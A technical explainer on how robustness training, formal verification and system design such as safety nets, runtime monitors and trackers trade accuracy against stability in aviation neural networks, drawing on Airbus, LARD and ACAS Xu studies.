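After finding that about 45% of test points were unstable, Airbus tried data augmentation and certified training on its loads-to-stress networks. Ducoffe reported the results for these research prototypes in slides from November 2024, and Airbus does not seem to have published a full paper on the retraining since. The slides also list weight constraints that cap the Lipschitz constant, but give no results for them.

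In the first experiment, the engineers passed each set of loads x and a perturbed version x′ through the same network, and trained it on the sum of a performance loss and a stability loss:

loss_p(y, f(x)) + loss_s(y′, f(x′))

The difficulty is choosing y′, the label for the perturbed loads x′. Ducoffe gives two rules. The first uses the correct stress for the original loads, so y′ = y. The second, called stability clipping, uses the network's prediction at x′ and moves it to the nearest limit of the permitted band if it lies outside, so a prediction inside the band produces no stability loss. A third option would be to run the original physics calculation on x′ and use the result.

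The three labels can differ widely. In the earlier hypothetical example, two loads partly cancel to give a stress of 20, and the permitted band runs from 19 to 21. But a 5% change in each load can raise the true stress to 25, and the network might predict 24 for those perturbed loads.

| Rule for the label y′ | Label | Effect on the prediction of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct stress for the original loads | 20 | Pulls it down by 4 |
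| Stability clipping | 21 | Pulls it down by 3 |
| Physics calculation for the perturbed loads | 25 | Pulls it up by 1 |

Both rules Airbus used would make this network more stable and less accurate. Clipping reduces accuracy less because it stops at the edge of the band. The physics label protects accuracy, but if the true stress is steeper than the band allows, the network will pass only with a different band.

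A conflict of this kind may explain Airbus's results. Ducoffe plotted the retrained models by accuracy and stability, with the original model as the accurate but unstable baseline. One region of the plot is labelled "stable but not accurate", and the goal was a model that is both. The slides don't distinguish between the possible causes, which include labels that contradict the physics, too much weight on the stability loss, and a network with too little capacity.

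Because instability was concentrated in some of the 81 outputs, the engineers trained a separate single-output network for each of five problem outputs, this time with certified training. At every training step, a program called Decomon computed the lowest and highest stress that the network could predict for loads within the permitted box. The loss had three parts: the usual prediction error, a penalty if the highest value exceeded the upper stability limit, and a penalty if the lowest value fell below the lower one. An advantage over capping the Lipschitz constant, which applies the same limit everywhere, is that these penalties do not push a network that is already stable to become flatter.

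The share of points on which an attack succeeded, which Ducoffe calls the fooling rate, was 5–10% lower than for the earlier models. Ducoffe calls the results promising. The drop could be in percentage points, which would take a rate of 40% down to 30–35%, or relative to the old rate, which would take it down to only 36–38%. Either way, many of the unstable points probably remained.

The slides give no prediction errors for the five retrained networks, so the accuracy lost in exchange for the improvement is unknown. Part of the improvement could also have come from giving each output its own network. To settle both questions, Airbus would have to train single-output networks with and without the bound penalties, on the same data, and report prediction error and proved stability for both. Five extra networks of this size would add little computation. Eighty-one would still be small compared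 with image classifiers, but they would multiply the work of verifying and documenting the component.

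## Cameras that look for runways: robust to which disturbance?

Airbus's stress network has to be robust only to changes in the loads it receives, but a network that looks for runways in camera images has to be robust to sensor noise, haze, low sun, a dirty lens and the aircraft's banking. It may handle one of these well and another badly, so it has a separate robustness figure for each. Training that raises one figure can lower another, and can also lower accuracy on undisturbed images.

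### Training against noise can hurt in fog

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) explained a conflict of this kind that an earlier team had noticed. They trained one network design on CIFAR-10 in several ways and tested each version under 15 artificial disturbances at five severities each. The last three columns give averages over the severities.

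| Training | Clean accuracy | Shot noise | Fog | Altered contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.3% | 67.7% | 90.0% | 82.3% |
| With random noise | 93.7% | 92.3% | 71.9% | 57.0% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 82.8% | 72.6% | 77.0% |
| AutoAugment | 96.9% | 78.3% | 94.6% | 95.3% |

Adding random noise to the training images raised accuracy under shot noise by 25 points, but lowered it by 2.6 points on clean images, 18 in fog and 25 at altered contrast. Mean accuracy over all 15 disturbances still rose from 77% to 83%, so an overall average does not show these losses. On ImageNet, noise training likewise raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 45% to 70% and lowered it in fog from 57% to 47%.

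Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradations of light and dark to fine differences between neighbouring pixels. In photographs, the broad patterns are much the strongest. Random noise is equally strong at every scale, so it obscures the fine patterns first, and a network trained with noise learns to rely on the broad ones. Fog and contrast changes mostly alter the broad patterns that the network now relies on.

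Two further tests by Yin and colleagues support this account. In the first, they added noise containing only the broadest patterns, and the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the two trained against perturbations. In the second, they put a filter that removes fine detail in front of a network and added no noise in training. Accuracy under shot noise rose to 74.5%, but accuracy fell to 81.9% in fog and to 92.4% on clean images.

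The loss of fine detail could matter more for a runway camera than for CIFAR-10. In an image 1,024 pixels wide with a 60° field of view, a runway 45 metres wide and six kilometres away spans about seven pixels. A network that has learned to ignore fine patterns might miss it, though this study did not test small objects.

The last row of the table shows that the conflict is not inevitable. AutoAugment is a varied mixture of image changes, originally tuned for clean accuracy. Yin and colleagues removed brightness and contrast changes from the mixture because those also appear in the test. The network trained on the remaining mixture still beat the ordinary one on clean images and on 14 of the 15 disturbances, but under shot noise it was 14 points behind the network trained on noise.

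A disturbance that only resembles fog may be no help at all. Yin and colleagues made random patterns with the same average mix of broad and fine waves as fog, and trained a network on those. Its accuracy in the thickest fog was 46%, against 74% for the ordinary network. They suggest that a network can't easily learn to ignore broad patterns, because so much of what it needs is in them. Another likely reason is that fog acts on the scene and isn't simply laid over it. The usual model of fog is

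recorded brightness = t × true brightness + (1 − t) × A, with t = e^(−βd)

where d is the distance to the object, β the density of the fog and A the fog's own brightness. Fog shrinks the differences within the picture, and more so for distant objects. Random patterns don't do that.

More recent work has trained detectors on simulated fog. Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, studied drone detection with a ground-based camera. They trained two copies of the same detector, one on clear images and one on a mixture of clear and foggy images, and tested both at ten fog densities. They measured performance by mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 1 that rises when a detector finds more objects, raises fewer false alarms and draws tighter boxes around what it finds.

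The score of the detector trained on clear images fell by 96% between clear air and the thickest fog, with most of the drop in light to moderate fog. Training a detector on foggy images raised the score by up to 0.320 at a given fog density, but that detector also failed in the thickest fog, and its clear-sky accuracy was 9.1% lower.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how often there is fog. Suppose the clear-sky score had been 0.60, so that fog training lowered it by 0.055. Even if every foggy image gained the full 0.320, the average over all images would improve only if more than about one in seven were foggy. A designer may accept a worse average to avoid a dangerous failure in fog, but should know how much worse it would be.

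The numbers themselves won't apply to a runway camera. The team didn't know how far away the objects in its images were, so the fog densities in this test don't correspond to any visibility in metres. The team made the fog thickest at the centre of each picture, which is where most of the drones are, because operators had kept the camera pointed at them.

### An Airbus classifier for taxiing

Pilots taxiing an aircraft have to watch for people, vehicles and other aircraft while also managing the flight. Airbus filmed 400 flights over two years for its project on autonomous taxiing, take-off and landing, and has used the videos to train networks that could help pilots. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024) verifies one of these networks, a prototype that Airbus does not intend to install as it stands.

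The classifier labels a small greyscale image, centred on one object, as "aircraft", "vehicle", "person" or "negative" (no object). The images shrink from 224 × 224 to 32 × 32 pixels before they reach the network, which has about 8,000 neurons. It classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly, a clean accuracy of 85.3%.

For each correctly classified image, the team asked a verifier called Marabou whether any permitted disturbance could change the answer. They defined three disturbances on pixel values from 0 to 1:

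- Noise changes every pixel independently by up to ε.
- A brightness shift adds the same number to every pixel.
- A contrast change multiplies each pixel's distance from a fixed mean grey by the same factor, so 10% means any factor from 0.9 to 1.1.

The verifier finished its analysis of 1,097 images for noise and brightness, and of all 1,145 for contrast.

| Disturbance | Largest size | Proved robust | Answer can change | Undecided |
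|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.1 | 97.8% | 2.2% | 0% |
| Brightness | 0.5 | 87.3% | 12.7% | 0% |
| Contrast | 10% | 96.3% | 3.7% | 0% |
| Contrast | 50% | 73.3% | 26.7% | 0% |
| Contrast | 90% | 21.0% | 78.7% | 0.3% |
| Noise | 0.05 | 21.4% | 29.6% | 49.0% |
| Noise | 0.1 | 1.3% | 75.6% | 23.2% |

These percentages leave out the images that the classifier got wrong without any disturbance. Of all 1,342 test images, 80.0% were classified correctly and proved robust to brightness shifts up to 0.1, 82.2% to contrast changes up to 10%, and 17.5% to noise up to 0.05. Many of the noise problems remained undecided, so the true figure for noise could be as high as 61%. Adding a brightness shift of up to 0.1 to the noise reduced the number of images proved robust from 235 to 194.

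Elboher and colleagues conclude that the classifier is considerably more vulnerable to noise than to changes in brightness or contrast. They find this somewhat reassuring, because better sensors and filtering can reduce noise, whereas nobody can control outdoor light.

Adding 0.05 to every pixel is one of the noise patterns permitted at ε = 0.05, so a network can never be more robust to noise than to a brightness change of the same size. The comparison could therefore only show how large the gap was. "Noise" here also means the worst permitted pattern, not typical sensor noise.

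The 87.3% brightness result covers some images that no camera could record, because the formula lets a pixel go above 1, the value for pure white. A real sensor stops at 1, so an overexposed camera records a white patch with no detail. The result omits these saturated images.

The team tested five noise levels and six brightness levels, which gives 30 combinations per image, and allowed the verifier up to six and a quarter hours for each. They didn't have to solve every combination separately, which would have taken far longer, because the properties are monotonic. If an image fails for a small range of disturbances, it also fails for any larger range that includes it, and if it is proved robust for a large range, it is robust for every smaller range within it.

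The search starts at the highest noise level and lowest brightness level. If the verifier proves the image robust there, the image is also robust at every lower noise level with that brightness, and the search moves to the next brightness level. If the verifier finds a failure, every higher brightness at that noise level also fails, and the search moves to the next lower noise level. Each result removes a row or column from the grid, so the search needs about ten verifier runs instead of 30, unless the verifier runs out of time. Overall, this method avoided 59% of the verifier runs. For changes in contrast alone, which had nine levels, a binary search avoided 62%.

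The study measures the robustness of one network but doesn't compare it with any version trained to be more robust, so Airbus can't use the results to work out how much of the 85.3% it would have to give up to raise the 17.5%.

### Runways at unfamiliar airports

Most of the public evidence on runway detection comes from the LARD image collections. *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) provides mostly synthetic views of runways from the approach path, along with hand-labelled frames from real landings. Its successor, *LARD 2.0*, has about 110,000 synthetic images from 260 airports, made with five image sources. Some lay satellite photographs over the terrain, while X-Plane and Flight Simulator build the scene in three dimensions.

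The dataset's makers put about half of the airports in the training set and kept the others for testing, so a detector can't score well by memorising a place. A YOLOv8 detector trained on runways inside the operational design domain reached an mAP of 0.697 at the unseen airports. The paper gives no score for familiar airports, so the drop in mAP caused by unfamiliarity alone is unknown.

Performance does drop when the images come from a different source. A detector trained only on X-Plane images worked well on other X-Plane images but poorly on every other source. Training on all five sources gave the best average. A designer who trains and tests in the same simulator could therefore measure a high clean accuracy that partly reflects how that simulator draws runways.

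*LARD 2.0* also appears to show a trade-off. It defines a margin around the design domain, where at least one angle or distance exceeds its normal limit but stays within twice that limit. One detector was trained on runways inside the domain, and another on runways in both the domain and the margin.

| Trained on runways in | mAP, domain only | mAP, domain and margin | mAP, margin runways optional |
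|---|---|---|---|
| The domain | 0.697 | 0.650 | 0.688 |
| The domain and margin | 0.627 | 0.694 | 0.698 |

In the first column, the second detector, which had the wider training, scores 0.07 lower inside the domain than the first. But that score counts every runway detected in the margin as a false alarm, even when it is real, and the second detector found 7,808 of the 8,178 margin runways, compared with 4,632 for the first. The last column removes this penalty by counting whichever margin runways give the detector its best score. The second detector then scores slightly higher, which suggests that most of the apparent loss came from the scoring rule.

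The extra detections could still be harmful. If another function treats every detected runway as one the aircraft may land on, a detection outside the domain could be a real error. Whether it is an error depends on the requirement, so the engineers have to write it before they compare the detectors.

None of these results covers bad weather. *LARD 2.0* keeps to clear conditions because some of its image sources can't produce anything else, but it describes plans to add clouds, night and seasons with the flight simulators. Its figures don't show how much clear-weather performance a runway detector would lose if it were trained for fog. The drone study measures the loss from fog training, but for a different task.

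### From runway corners to a position

Once a landing system has found the runway, it has to work out the aircraft's position from known points on the runway, such as the corners. A mistake of a few pixels in locating those points can cause an error of hundreds of metres in the estimated position.

Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues verified a Boeing prototype that marks 16 such points (*Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation*, 2023). The network has 75 layers and about two million adjustable numbers, and it takes camera images reduced from 4,000 × 3,096 pixels to 112 × 112. All 16 points had to stay on exactly the same pixels under any permitted disturbance. The team tried 20 images, with up to three hours for each problem.

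| Disturbance | Largest size | Points stay put | Points can move | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.0005 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Brightness | 0.05 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Contrast | 0.005 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Contrast | 0.05 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Noise | 0.00000001 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise | 0.001 | 0 | 8 | 12 |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image. The proofs at 0.00000001 therefore cover only changes too small for a camera to register. The network did better when noise affected only small patches around the points. At a noise level of 0.01, the points stayed in place in every image when the patches were two pixels wide, but in no image when they were 64 pixels wide.

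The requirement is harsh on corners near the border between two pixels. A tiny change can push such a corner across the border, and the test counts that the same as a move across the whole image. The test is also lenient, because it checks only stability, so a point that is consistently in the wrong place passes. Kouvaros and colleagues give no figure for the network's accuracy, so their study, too, can't show whether greater robustness lowers accuracy.

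*Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024) criticises this work for leaving out the position calculation that follows the network. Pixel errors of the same size can affect that calculation very differently. If every corner moves one pixel to the left, the calculated position changes little, but if the corners move apart, the runway seems closer. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) therefore sets requirements on the points jointly.

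In *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, Theau and Ducoffe (2026) trained a network to find the four runway corners in *LARD 2.0* images and passed the predicted corners to a standard position solver. On 1,000 undisturbed images the median position error was 201 metres, or 5.9% of the distance. When they gave the solver the true corners instead, the median was 70 metres.

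They then searched for the combination of camera roll and contrast that caused the largest position error in each of 100 images, allowing roll of up to 10° either way and contrast between 0.7 and 1.4 times normal. The search divides this range into rectangles and concentrates on those that could still contain the worst case. After two seconds of searching per image, the median error exceeded 1,000 metres. A standard gradient attack levelled off near 500 metres and found smaller errors than trying random values did, so an engineer who relied on it would have reported about half the error.

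The measure mixes two failures with different consequences. If the network missed the runway or found fewer than four corners, Theau and Ducoffe recorded an error of 5,000 metres. A missed runway can be much safer than a wrong position, because the crew knows that the system has not produced a position and can go around. Their acceptable error of up to 1,000 metres is also generous for an aircraft that may be only 300 metres from the runway. They did not train a more robust version, so here too any loss of clean accuracy from added robustness is unmeasured.

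Using more points may improve both accuracy and robustness. In *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (2026), increasing the number of points from four to 20 reduced the bound on undetected error along the approach path from over 400 metres to about 32 metres, at a distance of one kilometre.

In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) tested a classifier that judges whether a runway is visible, meant to help a pilot decide whether to continue an approach. Its developers had trained it on LARD images without a robustness objective. The verifier could prove that the classifier's answer would stay correct for only 16% of test images when the camera moved by up to 10 centimetres, and for 1% when it turned by up to 1°.

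In the geometry of *LARD 2.0*, moving sideways by 10 centimetres shifts a runway 280 metres away by a third of a pixel, while turning by 1° shifts the picture by about 15 pixels, so it is unsurprising that turning was harder. But 16% is remarkably low for a shift of a third of a pixel. The remaining 84% isn't a failure rate, because it includes images that the classifier got wrong without any disturbance and may include some for which the bounds were too loose to give a proof.

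Durand and colleagues also checked networks from the verification competition. For CIFAR-10, they proved robustness on 69% of images when the camera rolled by up to 5°, but on only 7% when it turned sideways by the same angle. Image rotation is a common form of data augmentation, which may be one reason the result was better for roll.

### Turning flight conditions into ranges

Before testing or training a vision model, the designer has to decide how large each disturbance can get. A range that is too narrow leaves out dangerous conditions. If the range is too wide, it includes images that the network will never receive or that have a different right answer, and learning to handle them may reduce accuracy on undisturbed images.

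Weather gives a range through visibility. By the usual definition, visibility V is the distance at which about 5% of an object's contrast remains, so β in the fog formula is about 3/V and the share of contrast left at distance d is e^(−3d/V). With a visibility of two kilometres:

| Distance to the runway | Contrast left |
|---|---|
| 280 m | 66% |
| 1,000 m | 22% |
| 2,500 m | 2.4% |
| 6,000 m | 0.01% |

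If runway markings are brighter than the asphalt by 0.4 of the full range in clear air, then beyond about three kilometres in this fog the difference is less than one step of an 8-bit sensor, and the runway disappears from the image. If the designer sets a single contrast range for the whole approach and labels all the training images "runway", the network learns to report a runway when the image is blank grey. This causes false alarms in clear weather too, and it doesn't improve safety, because the correct output for blank grey is "no runway". The contrast range therefore has to depend on distance, and beyond some distance the label has to change to "no runway".

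Lighting limits depend on the times of day and sun angles in the design domain, and on how well the camera's automatic exposure corrects for them. The designer can set the range by recording the variation in brightness that remains after correction on a number of flights. The simulated change should apply to the light before it reaches the sensor, so that bright areas turn white and lose detail as they would in a real camera.

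If nobody is attacking the camera, testing with random samples of its measured sensor noise is closer to what happens in flight than testing with the worst pattern of errors within a limit ε. The designer can measure the noise by photographing an evenly lit card many times and recording how much each pixel varies. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.015. In a 32 × 32 image, about one pixel will then be off by more than 0.05, so ε = 0.05 seems a sensible limit. Even within that limit, the worst combination of small errors does far more harm than a typical one, as with the stress predictor's 216 loads. If a score depends equally on all 1,024 pixels, the worst pattern moves it about a hundred times as far as the sensor's noise does.

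Limits on vibration and blur are easiest to express in pixels. In the *LARD 2.0* geometry, vibration that tilts the camera mount by 0.1° moves the picture by about 1.5 pixels. Blur from dirt or poor focus can also be measured in pixels, and its effect depends on the size of the runway in the image. A blur seven pixels wide would smear out the runway at six kilometres but hardly matter at one kilometre, where the runway is 40 pixels across.

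Flight dynamics limit the camera's angle. Theau and Ducoffe associate roll of up to 5° with crosswinds and light turbulence, 10–15° with heavy turbulence and tight manoeuvres, and 20–30° with extreme conditions, and note that airliners rarely bank more steeply than 30°. *LARD 2.0* instead sets the limit by distance, allowing up to 30° of roll from 6,000 to 4,500 metres before the runway, 15° from there to 2,500 metres, and 10° after that.

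Theau and Ducoffe found that, within 2,600 metres of the runway, adding about 15° of roll was enough to make 90% of position estimates fail. At most of those distances, the *LARD 2.0* images already contain up to 10° of roll, so the addition can produce a bank of 25°, far outside the domain. A pilot who banks that steeply so close to the ground should abandon the landing. Training a network to handle such banks might reduce its accuracy on ordinary approaches without making any of them safer.

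Wide ranges also make robustness harder to prove. For a network that reads handwritten digits, Durand and colleagues proved robustness on 76% of images when the camera could turn sideways by up to 1°, on 25% at 5° and on none at 10°. Some of that loss comes from how software simulates the turn. On CIFAR-10, with turns of up to 2.5°, they proved robustness on 34% of images when the empty edge of the turned image was filled with black, and on 42% when it was filled with mirrored picture content. A real camera leaves no empty edge, so a designer who trains a network to tolerate black borders may give up performance for robustness to an artefact of the test.

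A range of severities that stops too early is just as misleading. The drone detector lost most of its score within a narrow band of fog densities, so a single foggy test could have shown almost no loss or almost total failure. The designer should measure performance at several severities up to the edge of the domain. After retraining the network against the disturbance, the designer can repeat the same measurements on the original and retrained networks, including on undisturbed images, to see how much performance was lost in exchange for the added robustness.

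## Designing the system around an imperfect model

If training a network for fog reduces its performance in clear air too much, the designer can keep the more accurate network and change the system around it. The system might store the right answers to cases the network gets wrong, reject doubtful outputs, combine several camera frames, or switch to a simpler function. These changes preserve accuracy in clear air but use more memory, reduce availability or take more time.

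### Storing the exceptions in collision avoidance

ACAS Xu chooses among five horizontal advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. Its tables hold a score for each advisory at every point on a grid of encounters, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Each point specifies the distance to the other aircraft, its bearing, its relative heading, both speeds, and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. The system uses a separate table for each of the five possible previous advisories. According to *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, each table covers nearly 90 million encounters and takes up 944 MB.

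The advisory has to change abruptly somewhere. If an intruder approaches from slightly left or right of straight ahead, the better turn may be toward the opposite side. A gradual transition between a left turn and a right turn would pass through flying straight on, which is worse than either, so a small perturbation can rightly change the advisory when the intruder is almost straight ahead.

The system should still not switch back and forth when sensor noise moves the measured bearing from one side to the other. The tables make this less likely because the cost of each advisory depends on the previous one. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey and colleagues, 2021) points out that part of the tables adds 4,000 to the cost of returning to "clear of conflict" after a turn advisory. The aircraft therefore keeps turning until flying straight is better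 by at least that much.

The networks that replace these tables usually estimate the costs of the five advisories, and ordinary software picks the advisory with the lowest estimate. If no estimate is off by more than e, the network can reverse the order of two advisories only where their true costs differ by 2e or less. Its wrong advisories therefore tend to lie near the boundaries where the best advisory changes. Costs are hardest to estimate where they jump. Damour and colleagues found that some costs switch quickly from 0 to 15,000 at ranges below 5,000 feet.

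In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018), Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen split the table into subtables, trained a small network on each, and changed the training to improve the regions the networks represented badly. In simulation, the networks performed as well as the table.

A point-by-point comparison is less favourable to the networks. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* compared five networks from an early, widely used set with the tables. The networks gave the table's advisory in 92% to 99% of the encounters that need no manoeuvre, but in only 57% to 70% of those that do. An overall accuracy figure would hide this gap. For example, one network matched the table in 97.8% of the encounters that need no manoeuvre and 57.4% of the others, so if nine encounters in ten needed no manoeuvre, its overall accuracy would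 be about 94%.

Both results can be right. If a network advises "weak left" where the table has "strong left", the comparison counts it as an error, but the advisory may still prevent a collision. Damour and colleagues found that the costs of different advisories are nearly equal at very short range. The early networks also predate the 2020 standard for ACAS Xu, so some of the mismatch may come from changes to the tables. A designer using the networks must still account for every disagreement.

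Damour and colleagues kept the parts of the table that the network gets wrong. They divided the space of encounters into boxes whose corners are neighbouring grid points. For each box, a verifier checked that the network could give only advisories that the table gives at the corners. In 87% of the boxes, the table gives the same advisory at every corner, so the network has to give that advisory throughout the box. Where the corners have different advisories, the network may place the boundary between them anywhere in the box. Boxes that fail the check go into a stored extract of the table, called a *safety net*. In flight, a check module looks up the current encounter in the safety net and uses the network only if it finds nothing there.

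The check covers both the grid points and the space between them, but it is slow. The team fixed both aircraft's speeds and the time to loss of vertical separation, which left 304,000 boxes to check. Fast bounds settled many of these in about 15 minutes, and exact solvers needed two to three days for the rest. Covering all combinations of speed would mean about 36.8 million boxes, which would take the exact solvers at least eight months at the same rate.

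Later papers give different figures for the memory this hybrid takes. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* reports 122 to 218 MB for the networks and at most 162 kB for the stored boxes, while *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* reports about 65 MB in total. Both are far below the 4 GB that the full tables take.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* runs the networks on every grid point instead of using a verifier. It compares each output with the table and stores every point where they differ. It does this for two simplified open-source systems. HCAS gives the five turn advisories, and VCAS gives nine advisories about climbing and descending.

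| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Hidden layers in each network | 3 of 100 neurons | 5 of 100 neurons |
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Stored exceptions | about 7,500 | about 814,000 |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total memory | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

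The combined system of network and stored exceptions gives the table's advisory at every grid point, however inaccurate the network is. A less accurate network requires more stored exceptions, so its errors increase memory use rather than produce wrong advisories. Networks with three to five hidden layers of 50 to 100 neurons worked best. Larger networks took more memory without reliably reducing the number of exceptions.

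The paper compares these totals with the 4 GiB of the full ACAS X tables, but HCAS and VCAS cover far fewer encounters. A plain array that holds one advisory per grid point, at one byte each, would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than the hybrids take. The paper estimates that storing the exceptions more compactly would shrink the VCAS hybrid to about 20 MiB. The networks therefore save little or nothing on grids this small. They might save much more on a full-size grid, but this has not been tested. The paper gives the size of that grid as about 1.2 billion encounters for each part of ACAS Xu, compared with 53,792 for each part of HCAS.

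The sweep also proves nothing about encounters between grid points. The hybrid rounds each encounter to the nearest point, whereas the original system interpolates the costs between points. HCAS has a grid point every 9° of bearing, so rounding can shift the intruder's bearing by up to 4.5°. At a range of 10,000 feet, that moves the intruder nearly 800 feet to one side. Rounding therefore perturbs the input, probably by more than the sensor noise does.

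Compressing a finite lookup table may not require a neural network. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* converts each table into a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the encounter's position on the grid and stores identical branches only once. The result matches the table at every grid point and takes up 1.8 to 2.8 MB per table. On four small onboard computers, it took 3 to 7 microseconds on average to produce an advisory, while the networks took 72 to 514.

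These diagrams store only the best advisory, so they can't handle several intruders at once, when ACAS Xu has to combine the costs for each intruder. Safety Nets built from networks that learned only the best advisory should have the same limitation.

An exact copy also reproduces any faults in the table. When the diagrams' developers checked ten safety requirements that other researchers had written for the networks, four of the requirements failed for at least one of the five tables. A safety net would repeat those failures because it uses the table as the definition of correct behavior.

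All these methods depend on a finite list of inputs with the right answer to each. No such list exists for camera images, because even a greyscale image of only 32 × 32 pixels has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible versions. Storing the test images that the network got wrong would not solve the problem, because the camera will almost certainly never record exactly the same image again. A system that uses images therefore has to recognise doubtful images that it has not processed before.

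### Rejecting doubtful outputs

A *runtime monitor* is a separate function that checks the model's input or output in flight and can reject it. The simplest monitors compare inputs with fixed limits and can reject an image that is almost entirely white or was taken at a bank angle outside the operational design domain. An out-of-distribution detector measures how far an input, or the network's internal response to it, lies from the training data. Other monitors estimate the model's uncertainty, for example by measuring how much several separately trained networks disagree.

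Suppose that a model is wrong on 2% of inputs, and that a monitor rejects 90% of its wrong outputs and 3% of its correct ones. For 10,000 inputs, this gives:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 9,506 | 294 | 9,800 |
| Wrong | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Total | 9,526 | 474 | 10,000 |

Undetected errors fall from 2% to 0.2% of inputs, but the system now gives no answer for 4.7% of inputs. The monitor makes the system more robust but reduces its *availability*, the share of the time that it gives an answer. A stricter monitor might reject 99% of wrong outputs and 20% of correct ones. That would cut undetected errors to 0.02% of inputs but leave 21.6% without an answer.

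Most of the 474 rejected outputs were correct, so a more accurate model would improve availability only slightly. Halving the model's error rate from 2% to 1% would halve the undetected errors but reduce rejections only from 4.7% to 3.9%. To improve availability much further, the designer would have to reduce the monitor's false alarms.

A monitor can also affect the choice between an accurate model and a robust one. Suppose model A is wrong on 2% of images in clear air and 20% in haze, while model B, trained for haze, is wrong on 4% and 8%. The same monitor rejects 3% of each model's correct outputs in both conditions.

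| Conditions | A: undetected errors | A: rejected | B: undetected errors | B: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air, monitor catches 90% of errors | 0.2% | 4.7% | 0.4% | 6.5% |
| Haze, monitor catches 90% of errors | 2.0% | 20.4% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| Haze, monitor catches 50% of errors | 10.0% | 12.4% | 4.0% | 6.8% |

If haze is rare and the monitor works as well in haze as in clear air, the designer might choose A and accept that it often gives no answer in haze. If haze also makes the monitor worse, A is far more dangerous, because its undetected errors rise from 2% to 10%. Its rejection rate also falls from 20.4% to 12.4%, so an airline that recorded only rejections would think the system was working better.

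*SmOOD* measures the performance of a real monitor, although the networks it monitors are ones that aircraft designers use on the ground. These networks predict an aircraft's maximum take-off weight, its time to climb to a set altitude, and the runway length it needs to take off, or to stop if an engine fails. The monitor makes small random changes to each input and measures how much the prediction and its slope vary. A second model, trained on inputs for which the network's error is known, uses these variations to estimate whether the error is likely to be large. If it is, a slow simulation computes the answer instead.

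| Quantity | Large errors caught | Share of rejections that were justified | Reduction in average error | Time for the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take-off weight | 91% | 72% | 47% | 2 min 38 s |
| Time to climb | 93% | 70% | 45% | 12 min 31 s |
| Runway length | 73% | 76% | 12% | 1 min 54 s |

The simulation alone took almost three hours for the same test, and the networks alone took less than 0.02 seconds, so the hybrid lost most of the networks' speed advantage. Judging from the figures for time to climb, the monitor sent about 137 of the 1,960 test designs (7%) to the simulation, at roughly five seconds each. Those simulations took up nearly all of the hybrid's 12 and a half minutes.

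An aircraft often can't fall back on the calculation that the network replaced, because a delay of five seconds would be far too long for a landing system close to the ground. The same delay hardly matters to an engineer, or to a maintenance planner who uses a stress predictor after the flight.

Uncertainty estimates can fail on the inputs where the designer needs them most. *SmOOD* also tested Gaussian processes, which give an uncertainty estimate with each prediction. The estimated uncertainty was no higher on inputs with large prediction errors than on the others, and its median was slightly lower.

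*SmOOD*'s monitor relies on errors occurring where the network is unusually sensitive, so it would probably accept outputs that are stable but wrong. Training the network for stability might therefore weaken this kind of monitor, since the remaining errors would no longer coincide with high sensitivity. The monitor would also work poorly with a collision-avoidance network, whose output should be sensitive near the boundary between two advisories. It would reject many correct answers there.

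### Combining successive frames

A camera that takes 20 images a second gives a network many chances to detect the same object. A *tracker* links detections in successive frames into the path of one object, predicts where the object should appear next, and ignores detections that don't fit that path. It can keep following an object that the network misses in one frame, and discard a false alarm that appears in only one frame.

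*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) uses a network that detects other aircraft in camera images as its main example. The report comes from a joint project between EASA and Daedalean, the Swiss company that developed the system. Its safety assessment includes tracking, out-of-distribution detection and uncertainty estimates. For any guarantee about performance on new data, the report requires a check that inputs match the distribution identified during development. A tracker alone would not meet that condition, because it can follow an object smoothly through images unlike any in the training set.

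Suppose a network misses a visible aircraft in 10% of frames, and a tracker reports the aircraft if at least three of the last five frames contain a detection. If the misses were independent, the tracker would fail to report the aircraft only 0.9% of the time.

The network's misses in successive frames are not independent, because frames a twentieth of a second apart show almost the same scene. An aircraft that is hard to see against a dark hillside in one frame will be hard to see in the next four. Suppose the background hides the aircraft completely in 9% of encounters, and the network misses only 1.1% of frames in the rest. The network then misses 10% of frames overall, and the tracker fails in 9% of encounters. If the misses were independent, a test on separate, shuffled images would give the same 10% miss rate, but the tracker would fail much less often. The designer therefore has to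 test the tracker on whole sequences and count the encounters in which it fails, rather than the frames the network misses.

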